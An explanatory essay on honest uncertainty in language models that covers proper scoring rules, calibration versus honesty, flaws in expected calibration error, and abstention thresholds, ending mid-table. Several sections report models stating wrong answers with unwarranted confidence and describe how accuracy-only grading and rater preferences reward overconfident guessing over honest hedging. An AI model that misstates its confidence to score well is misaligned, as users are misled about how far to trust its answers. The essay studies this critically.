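# Whether honest uncertainty can coexist with maximal task performance

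## Honest reports, calibration and task performance

A system that answers questions can also give the probability that each answer is right. Weather forecasters have long given probabilities of rain, and people now want language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give probabilities for their answers. Honest uncertainty means that the probability a system states is the one it acts on. Statisticians and meteorologists have long studied whether a system can be honest in this sense and still do its task as well as possible. AI researchers returned to the question because language models often present falsehoods as certain.

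In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose a model in this position is 30% sure of its best guess at the date. It can give only the date, abstain (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"), or give the date and write "30%" next to it. The probability of being right that a model writes with its answer is called its stated confidence.

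Which of these replies is best depends on the grading. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and "I don't know" counts as not correct. A penalised score might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. To put all three replies on the Brier scale, the grader must treat a bare guess as a claim of 100% and choose a value for abstaining. The table uses 0.25, the score for a stated probability of 50% whether the answer is right or wrong.

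| Reply | Expected accuracy | Expected penalised score | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess outright | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guess, with "30%" | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.21 |

The two guesses tie on accuracy, and abstaining comes last. Abstaining wins on the penalised score, because with these points a guess has a positive expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The guess with "30%" wins on the Brier score. The Brier score is a scoring rule, a function that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. It is also proper, which means that its expected value is best when the report is honest. A model that is 30% sure but says "60%" has an expected Brier score of 0.30 instead of 0.21, and lower is better.

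### Honesty and calibration come apart

A report is honest if the probability stated is the one the speaker holds. A speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. A single answer can be honest or dishonest, but calibration can only be measured over many answers, because each one is either right or wrong.

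In meteorology, Murphy's (1993) *What is a good forecast?* Distinguishes two properties that can occur separately. "Consistency" is the match between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts, and "quality" is the match between the forecasts and the weather.

Take a sincere forecaster who studies her charts, concludes that rain is 90% likely, and announces 90%. Over a few years it rains on 60 of every 100 such days. Every announcement was honest, and her calibration is terrible. (If she looks up her record and learns this, the probability she holds ought to become 60%, and from then on "90%" would be a lie.)

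A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without ever reporting honestly. Suppose he works in a town where it rains on 30% of days. From his charts, he correctly works out that the chance of rain is 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, but he announces 30% every day. He is calibrated because it rains on 30% of the days when he says 30%, but he never announces the probability he believes.

"The probability he holds" has a clear meaning for a person, but for a language model someone has to choose a proxy. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) treat a model as uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again, and they argue that its wording should show that uncertainty. The birthday replies fail this standard whatever the correct date is, because the model gave three different dates in three attempts and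 expressed no doubt about any of them. The proxy is imperfect because a model can repeat the same wrong date every time. Yona and colleagues class such confident errors as "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

Papers on this topic use terms inconsistently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing results. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, which is close to honesty as defined above. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" for the match between confidence and correctness, which is calibration. A paper that reports good calibration may also have measured probabilities inside the model that users never see. *The Polite Liar* (2025) is about this situation, in which a model's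 internal probability is a well-calibrated 70% but it states its answer without qualification.

### Why calibration alone is cheap

A forecaster who says 30% every day can be calibrated using only the town's rainfall records, without looking at a weather chart. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, give a short proof that calibration and accuracy are independent. If there are two equally common kinds of case, one where the event always happens and one where it never does, a predictor that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but sorts the cases no better than chance. A predictor that says 51% for the sure events and 49% for the impossible ones sorts every case correctly but is very badly calibrated, since the events it calls 51% likely happen every time.

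Torabian and Urner also show that calibration and maximal accuracy together don't determine the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes the chance of rain is 10% on some days and 30% on equally many others, but announces 20% on all of them. The forecasts are still calibrated, and a listener who predicts rain only when the forecast is above 50% makes the same predictions as they would from the forecaster's true beliefs. So a forecaster, or a model, can have perfect calibration and the highest possible accuracy while misreporting its view every time.

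The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it marks "about 80%" has a gap of 20 points in that group. On a finite sample, a dishonest predictor can get a better ECE than an honest one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. An honest predictor states a different probability for nearly every event. If nearby probabilities are not grouped, each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured error is at least one third, while a predictor that says 50% for every event has an error close to zero.

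Grouping helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an honest predictor makes 100 forecasts, all for events with a chance near one half, and the evaluator sorts them into ten groups of ten. Luck alone produces a gap of about 12 points in a typical group. If every forecast is the same, all 100 fall into one group, and luck produces a gap of only about 4 points because more of the good and bad luck cancels. Hartline and colleagues prove that for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the error and often lowers it. They then construct a measure without this flaw. The advantage shrinks with large samples and coarse groups, so a big difference in ECE between two models is still informative, but a small one might be noise or might come from a model that has learned to give the same forecast every time.

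The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For rain, it compares wet days with dry ones. The man who always says 30% scores 0.5, but he would score about 0.90 if he announced the forecasts his charts supported. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, and halving them all leaves it unchanged, so it cannot test calibration or honesty.

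A forecast can also be calibrated and discriminating but still useless. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, meteorologists who study how to grade forecasts, give the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns high probability to each next word in a very large body of text, given the words before it. They do this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If the probabilities are too high over some class of texts, scaling them down lowers this loss, so pretraining pushes towards a form of calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally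 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and cite experiments in which pretrained models show related kinds of calibration.

A model's next-word probabilities can differ from the confidence expressed in its text. A pretrained model may spread probability sensibly over many dates, then output one of them without indicating that others were possible.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with example conversations for the model to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Where a program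 can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can use correctness-only training, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Papers often call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Training that rewards only correctness gives a right answer the same reward whether it is marked "30%" or "99%", so the reward doesn't constrain the stated confidence. The obvious fix is a joint reward, which depends on both the answer's correctness and the stated confidence, and much of the recent experimental work tests versions of it.

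### Four places where a conflict could lie

The claim that honesty reduces performance could be about the metric, the incentive, the model's limited capacity or the training process. Evidence for one of these versions is often weak evidence for the others, partly because "maximal performance" means something different in each.

A metric conflicts with honesty if its scoring formula gives an honest report a worse mark. Maximal performance here means the best expected score that the formula allows. ECE can penalize honesty in this way, as the constant forecast shows. Accuracy is a less simple case. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood, and a Model B that is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher under right-or-wrong grading. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues report results for a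 real pair much like this on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

This shows a penalty for abstaining. If Model A gave its best guess and honestly reported 30% confidence, it would tie with Model B, as in the table above, provided that the grader accepts a hedged date as an answer. Some graders don't, and then scoring by accuracy also penalizes the honest report.

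Maximal performance can mean maximizing everything the speaker gains from a score, which might include a prize, a sale or a place on a leaderboard. A false report may then be advantageous even if the metric itself rewards honesty. For example, if a forecasting contest scores each prediction properly but gives a prize only to the winner, a contestant may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky. In other cases, the incentive to be honest may simply be missing. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the hard question set Humanity's Last Exam, collects each model's stated confidence and reports a calibration error, but ranks the models by accuracy. Neither an honest "30%" nor a dishonest "99%" improves a model's ranking there.

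**Limited capacity.** A model's finite knowledge and size force it to make errors, but they don't necessarily force it to choose between honest uncertainty and maximal performance, meaning the best that this particular model could do. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The model can still assign 50% to each, which is honest, calibrated and the best it can do.

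A model that can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many right answers if it abstains to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues collected published values of AUROC, a measure of this ability, for factual questions. Most were between 0.70 and 0.85, though some were for models as old as GPT-4. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues argue that this trade-off between avoiding errors and giving correct answers mostly disappears if the model may answer and say how sure it is. It can then give a group of answers at 60% confidence, including the correct ones, without misleading anyone about the rest. Experiments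 are still needed to find out whether estimating its own confidence uses up capacity that a model needs for the task.

Even if some setting of the parameters would make a model both honest and maximally accurate, training may not find it. Maximal performance here means whatever the model has reached when the developers stop, given their data, reward and computing budget. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A reward fitted to their ratings therefore tends to score confident, fluent answers higher. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training left models more overconfident than they were after pretraining.

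A fixed set of training conversations in which the right reply is "I don't know" will include facts that a given model does know, so training on it teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have. If accuracy then drops, that is evidence against the training method, and a different method might avoid the drop on the same model.

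## Why a proper scoring rule makes the honest report best

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, which grades a forecast by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. He wanted a grading method that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews how statisticians have since developed the idea.

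A little algebra shows why it works. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and may announce any probability r. Her score will be (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry, so she expects

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

Her announcement r affects only the squared term, which is zero when r is 0.7 and positive otherwise. The same holds for any other belief p, where the expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the honest report, r = p, minimizes the expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and she can't reduce it by changing her report.

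The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r), and its slope in r is (r − 0.7) / (r(1 − r)). The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest at r = 0.7. The same argument also works for any other belief p.

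The table compares both rules with the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The forecaster in the table believes the event is 70% likely.

| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
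| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error rewards forecasters for claiming certainty, even though it looks like a reasonable measure. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger case, in which someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of one third produces a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball comes out, while giving each a probability of zero produces a total of only 1, although one of the colours is certain to appear.

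Even under a strictly proper scoring rule, the penalty for a small lie can be small. If a forecaster believes 70% but announces 75%, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0025, so even a slight outside reason to sound confident could outweigh the penalty.

### The convex curve behind every proper score

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, each of which can be described by a curve, G(p). With the score negated so that higher is better, G(p) is the reward that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 0 at p = 1.

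If the forecaster announces 90% whatever her belief, she gets −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it doesn't. Her expected reward therefore rises in a straight line from −0.81 at a belief of 0 to −0.01 at a belief of 1. This line touches the curve for honest reports at 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At a belief of 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so exaggerating lowers her expected reward by 0.04.

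A score is proper exactly when the line for each announcement touches the curve at the matching belief and never rises above it. A curve with such a line at every point is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper score. The score for announcing r is the height of the curve's tangent at r, read at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. This score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches, because announcements along a straight stretch share a tangent and so receive the same score.

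McCarthy stated this result in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery proved a version that also covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

A proper score stays proper if an evaluator multiplies it by a positive constant or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. Other adjustments can make it improper. For example, taking the square root of each Brier score gives the absolute error, which is improper. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, such as the local rainfall record, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the benefit of gaming the skill score fades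 as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### A proper score as a mixture of decisions

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, Schervish (1989) interpreted a proper score as the sum of the losses from the decisions people would make using a stated probability.

Levinstein explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it costs her 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home costs her 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she minimises her expected cost, she takes the umbrella whenever her probability of rain is above 2/5. Leaving it at home when it rains costs her 3 more than taking it would have, and taking it when it stays dry costs her 2 more than leaving it. These losses become 3/5 and 2/5 after rescaling. Grading her forecast by this loss gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper,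 since she takes the umbrella whether her forecast is 41% or 99%.

Suppose she doesn't know which decision she will face. For a decision with threshold q, her loss is 1 − q if she fails to act and the event happens, and q if she acts and it doesn't. Suppose also that all thresholds between 0 and 1 matter equally, and that she states r. If the event happens, she will have failed to act at every threshold above r, and those losses add up to (1 − r)²/2. If it doesn't happen, she will have acted at every threshold below r, and the losses add up to r²/2. Each total is half the Brier score for that outcome.

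This also shows how much the lie in the table worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% but acts on 90% makes the wrong choice only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. At a threshold q in that range, her expected loss is q − 0.7. These losses add up to 0.02, and doubling that to return to the Brier scale gives 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21.

Weighting the thresholds by 1/(q(1 − q)) instead gives the logarithmic score, which puts far more weight on decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein's example is fire insurance, where a homeowner would want a very different policy if the chance of the house burning down were 1% rather than 0.01%. Any weighting gives a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Levinstein assumes that stating or holding a probability doesn't change the chance of the event.

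The honest report is best whatever the weights, but the choice of weights can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. If an event always has a 5% chance, a forecaster who always says 0.1% beats one who always says 15% on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. Their expected losses exceed the honest forecast's by 0.002 and 0.010 respectively on the Brier score, and by 0.148 and 0.051 on the logarithmic score. When no model is perfect, which one counts as "the best-calibrated honest model" may therefore depend on the scoring rule.

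### Calibration and informativeness in one number

The forecaster who announces his town's 30% rain frequency every day has perfect calibration, but a proper score catches him.

Group the days by the probability he announced. In a group where he said r and it rained with frequency f, his average Brier score is (r − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over all groups and rearranging the second term gives

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

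Miscalibration is the average of (r − f)². Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency f and the overall frequency of rain. It differs from AUROC, though both measure how well the forecasts separate cases. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain times the overall frequency of dry days, which depends on the town and not on the forecaster.

In this town, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. His charts support a forecast of 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest.

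| Announcements | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 80% and 5% (honest) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The constant forecast ties with the honest one on ECE and beats the exaggerated one, but it has by far the worst Brier score. Exaggeration doesn't affect discrimination, because it changes the probability stated for each group without mixing the groups. A listener who knew the forecaster's habits could undo it.

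Murphy published this split for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to strictly proper scores for forecasts with any finite number of possible outcomes, including answers to multiple-choice questions. The split also means that a model can improve its Brier score by learning more about the subject while its calibration gets worse, so a better score alone is not evidence of better calibration.

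### The argument that honesty costs nothing

Propriety is half of an argument that honest uncertainty and maximal accuracy can coexist, and the other half is about accuracy. Suppose a question has three candidate answers, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being right.

1. Accuracy depends only on which answer the system puts first. If it gives the 50% candidate it will be right half the time, whatever it says about the other two and however confident it sounds.
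2. The system knows the true probabilities, so it can identify the top candidate.
3. The grader scores the probabilities with a strictly proper rule, so stating 50%, 30% and 20% gives the best expected score.
4. The system can produce the answer and the probabilities together, without one spoiling the other.

The same policy therefore gets both the best possible accuracy and the best possible score for its probabilities. Since neither can be improved, there is no trade-off between them, and the policy also gets the best possible total when a grader adds the two with any positive weights.

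The second premise can be weakened so that "true probabilities" means the best probabilities the system's evidence supports, which doesn't require omniscience. A system that can't tell two kinds of question apart should give both the same probabilities, and no other system with the same evidence would have a better expected score on either measure. The premise still requires the system to work out those probabilities from its evidence and express them, which real models can do only to a limited extent.

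The third premise is also limited to a score on all the candidates, whereas language models usually state a probability only for the answer they chose. "Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together" covers that case. The premise also assumes that the system aims for a good expected score, which isn't true of a contestant who gets a prize only for coming first.

Accuracy is a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery list it as the "zero-one score", which gives 1 point if the outcome with the highest stated probability happens. In the example, an honest report scores 0.5 on average, and no report scores higher. But reports of 90%, 5% and 5% or 34%, 33% and 33% also average 0.5. Only a report that gives a different candidate the highest probability scores lower.

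For a yes/no question, accuracy corresponds to Schervish's mixture with all the weight on the 50% threshold. Its curve is a V, which is convex but has two straight arms, so all reported probabilities on the same side of 50% earn the same score. Grading by accuracy alone therefore gives a system that always answers no reason either to misreport its probabilities or to report them honestly. Poor calibration in such a system is due to neglect and doesn't show that honest uncertainty conflicts with task performance.

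### When the model is too simple

The argument can fail if the model can't represent the probabilities it needs. For example, a yes/no question might come with an input x of 0, 1 or 10, each equally common, where the true probability of "yes" is 0.40, 0.52 or 0.95, respectively. The model must state a probability of the form a + bx, and it answers "yes" when that probability is above one half.

No straight line passes through all three points. Minimising the expected Brier score gives the line 0.432 + 0.052x, approximately. At x = 1 this line gives 0.484, just below one half, so the model answers "no" where "yes" is slightly more likely. The line 0.48 + 0.03x gives the more likely answer at every point but badly understates the probability at x = 10. In the table, the average gap is the average distance between stated and true probability.

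| Model | Stated probability at x = 0, 1, 10 | Accuracy | Brier score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 62.3% | 0.235 | 0.218 |
| Best Brier line | 0.43, 0.48, 0.95 | 67.7% | 0.180 | 0.024 |
| 0.48 + 0.03x | 0.48, 0.51, 0.78 | 69.0% | 0.191 | 0.087 |
| Curve through all three points | 0.40, 0.52, 0.95 | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0 |

Among straight lines, the model with the best Brier score is not the one with the best accuracy. The flat line is the only straight line with perfect calibration, because a sloping line gives three different probabilities and all three would have to be right. But the flat line also has the lowest accuracy of the four models. None of this involves dishonesty, since the model reports the only probabilities it has. The designer has to choose which errors to accept.

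The conflict is also small. The line 0.45 + 0.0506x is just above one half at x = 1 and reaches 69.0% accuracy with a Brier score of 0.1800, compared with 0.1798 for the line with the best Brier score. Other numbers could make the difference larger, but this example gives no reason to expect a large one in general.

A slightly richer model removes the trade-off between accuracy and Brier score. Adding a term in x² lets the curve pass through all three points (it is about 0.40 + 0.127x − 0.0072x²), which gives the best possible accuracy and Brier score. Separate outputs also work. The model can use 0.48 + 0.03x to choose its answer and 0.432 + 0.052x to state a probability, which gives 69.0% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.180. At x = 1 it then answers "yes" while giving "yes" a probability of 48%, which looks odd but doesn't worsen either score.

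Both remedies use extra parameters, three or four instead of two. Algebra alone can't determine whether a large language model could spare this capacity without performing worse at its task.

### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

Developers train most prediction models by minimising a proper score, which they call a loss. This does not guarantee calibration, though many people assume it does. The line with the best Brier score is a counterexample. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which minimising a proper loss does produce calibration.

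They start from the fact that a finished model is perfectly calibrated if and only if relabelling its outputs, for example by changing every 0.8 to 0.7, cannot lower a strictly proper loss. If it rains on exactly 80% of the days marked 80%, then 80% is already the best label for that group because the loss is strictly proper. If it rains on 70% of them, changing the label to 70% lowers the loss.

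The straight line with the lowest Brier score fails this test. Changing its three outputs to 0.40, 0.52 and 0.95 would lower the score further and raise its accuracy to 69.0%, but a model restricted to straight lines can't produce those outputs. The flat line passes because its only label is right. Passing therefore guarantees that a model is calibrated, but not that its outputs are informative.

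Błasiok and colleagues also show that the failure can be severe in logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve by minimising the logarithmic score. In their example, every input below −1 is a "no", every input above 1 is a "yes", and those in between are evenly split. The fitted curve climbs steadily through the middle region, even though the true probability there is 50% everywhere. The method could have forecast 50% for every input, which would have been perfectly calibrated. It doesn't, because telling "yes" inputs from "no" inputs lowers the score by more than the resulting miscalibration raises it.

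Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove a version with quantities in it. They allow only gentle relabellings, in which the size of the shift changes no faster than the stated probability itself. They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which compares outcomes with forecasts across the whole range and avoids the sudden jumps that ECE can make when forecasts move slightly. If *gap* is the largest reduction in the Brier score that a gentle relabelling can achieve, then

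(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

If no gentle relabelling of a model's predictions can lower its Brier score by more than 0.0004, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. This condition is much easier to meet than achieving the lowest possible loss, and a model can meet it while lacking most of the information about its subject.

Deep neural networks plausibly satisfy this condition, since a few extra layers can carry out a gentle relabelling and good training should already have found such an easy improvement. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, and they call the version that relies on the training algorithm to find the improvement informal and speculative. The heuristic is consistent with the record of earlier image classifiers, which were poorly calibrated. They were trained until they fitted small datasets perfectly, so a low training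 loss was a poor guide to their loss on new data. With enormous datasets, the examples used throughout training are much closer to new data.

In language model pretraining, the proper loss scores next-word probabilities, so the theorem covers only those. It gives no guarantee about the confidence a model states in its answers, or about any calibration after developers switch to training that rewards only correct answers.

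### Whether right/wrong labels are enough

Nair and Sinaga (2025), in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, argue that a model can't learn confidence that is both well calibrated and varied if it learns only whether each answer was right or wrong. They define this as an ECE below 0.1 and a standard deviation of confidence above 0.15. If they were right, a proper score would be little help in training, since right/wrong labels are usually all that a grader has.

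Their main argument is that a right/wrong label carries too little information to teach a model how confident to be. The label carries at most one bit, while telling apart eight levels of confidence takes three. A correct answer that warranted 60% confidence gets the same label as one that warranted 90%, so the model supposedly never learns the difference.

Each label carries at most one bit, but a model trains on many labels. If it answers 600 of 1,000 questions of one kind correctly and 900 of 1,000 of another kind, the labels together show clearly that it is more accurate on the second kind. Weather forecasters learn from this sort of feedback, since each day is either wet or dry.

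Nair and Sinaga also argue that training makes confidence collapse to a single value. Under a Brier loss, each right answer pushes the stated confidence c up in proportion to 1 − c, and they conclude that confidence in all correct answers drifts to the same level. They leave out the wrong answers, which push c down in proportion to c. On questions the model gets right 60% of the time, the average push is 0.6(1 − c) − 0.4c, or 0.6 − c, which is zero when c is 0.6. On questions it gets right 90% of the time, the average push is zero when c is 0.9. The model can't identify in advance which individual answers will be right, so it can't treat them separately.

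The paper is inconsistent on this point. One of its lemmas proves that the Brier score is lowest when confidence equals the true probability of being right. In its experiment on synthetic medical data, ordinary training on binary labels passed both of the paper's tests, with an ECE of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202.

The failures that Nair and Sinaga report elsewhere are weak evidence too. Their models were more than 99% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A perfectly calibrated model with 99% accuracy has an average confidence of 99%, and the standard deviation of its confidence can't be above about 0.10, so no perfectly calibrated model at that level of accuracy can pass the test for variety. They also treat the success of methods that adjust confidence after training as a separate matter, but those methods also fit their adjustments to right/wrong labels, using data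 held back from training.

A model needs many right/wrong labels to learn confidence from them, because it has to estimate frequencies. Estimating a success rate near 60% to within 5 points takes nearly 400 answers to questions of that kind, and a model with less data must estimate the rate partly from similar questions.

The collapse can also happen if a model gets every training example right. It then receives no "wrong" labels, so training only raises its confidence, however unsure it should be about new cases. Questions the model hasn't memorised provide the missing "wrong" labels.

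## Scoring answers when the model may say it does not know

A system that may decline questions picks its best answer, then decides whether to give it or abstain. Statisticians call this selective prediction and judge such a system by both its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its error rate on those answers. "I don't know" carries less information than a stated probability, since a listener learns only that the system's confidence fell below some cut-off, but a grader can score it without asking for a probability.

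### When abstaining is the better choice

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for a recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in a general form. Someone must first set penalties for each kind of error and for abstaining. The system then finds the answer with the lowest expected penalty, and gives it only if that penalty is below the one for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

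A test with points works the same way. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from giving it. Abstaining gives 0, so answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 and −3 points at these four penalties, so it should answer at the first two and abstain at the others. An evaluator who chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t).

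In this example, a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 80% sure on 20, 60% sure on 20 and 20% sure on the last 20, and it is right exactly that often in each group. The table shows what happens if it answers the groups from most to least confident and stops at different points. The best total for each penalty is in bold.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
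|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 | **20** |
| 95% and 80% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% | 54 | 48 | **36** | 0 |
| 95%, 80% and 60% | 80% | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 66 | **52** | 24 | −60 |
| All | 100% | 70 | 30 | 30% | **70** | 40 | −20 | −200 |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, which here climbs from 5% to 30%. The penalty affects which point on the curve is best, but not the curve itself.

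Sometimes nobody can put errors and abstentions on one scale. A hospital might instead cap the error rate and ask for as many answers as possible, or it might have enough staff to review a fifth of the cases and want the fewest errors on the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that these problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system should choose its best answer as if it had to answer everything, give that answer when the risk is below a cut-off, and abstain when the risk is above it. (Cases exactly on the cut-off may need a random choice.)

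So the option to abstain gives a system no reason to choose worse answers. If its accuracy drops, the drop comes entirely from questions it would have answered correctly but abstained on.

### Ranking answers matters more than calibration

The curve depends only on how the model ranks its answers from least to most risky. If the model above were badly overconfident and stated 99%, 97%, 88% and 70% for its four groups, the order would be the same, and so would the curve. A developer who wants an error rate of 10% can test the model on questions with known answers and find that the cut-off belongs between 88% and 97%.

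In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a model's curve falls short of a perfect ordering. A model with 70% accuracy that ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones could cover 70% of the questions without an error. At 80% coverage, 87.5% of its answers would be right, compared with 82.5% for the model in the table. No real model can be expected to reach this bound, because some questions are unpredictable even for an ideal predictor. Rabanser and Papernot separate the shortfall this causes from the shortfall due to a weak model, a bad ordering, small samples, and differences between training and use.

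Recalibration that keeps the order of the answers does not change the shortfall. Temperature scaling, the most common kind of recalibration, divides a network's raw scores by a constant. It can reorder answers slightly when there are more than two candidates, but Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it improved the expected calibration error and hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the shortfall the most, since the average ranks the images differently from any one network. Some recalibration methods, such as histogram binning, do harm because they give a whole range of confidences the same value, and the system then has to choose among the tied answers at random.

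They also describe how a developer can test whether an ordering could be improved, by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the information needed for a better ordering exists and the first model isn't using it.

Calibration matters again when someone else sets the threshold for answering. The next table compares three models that have the same answers to the same 100 questions. Each model uses its own confidence and the stated penalty for wrong answers to decide whether to answer or say it does not know.

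| Stated confidence in the four groups | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
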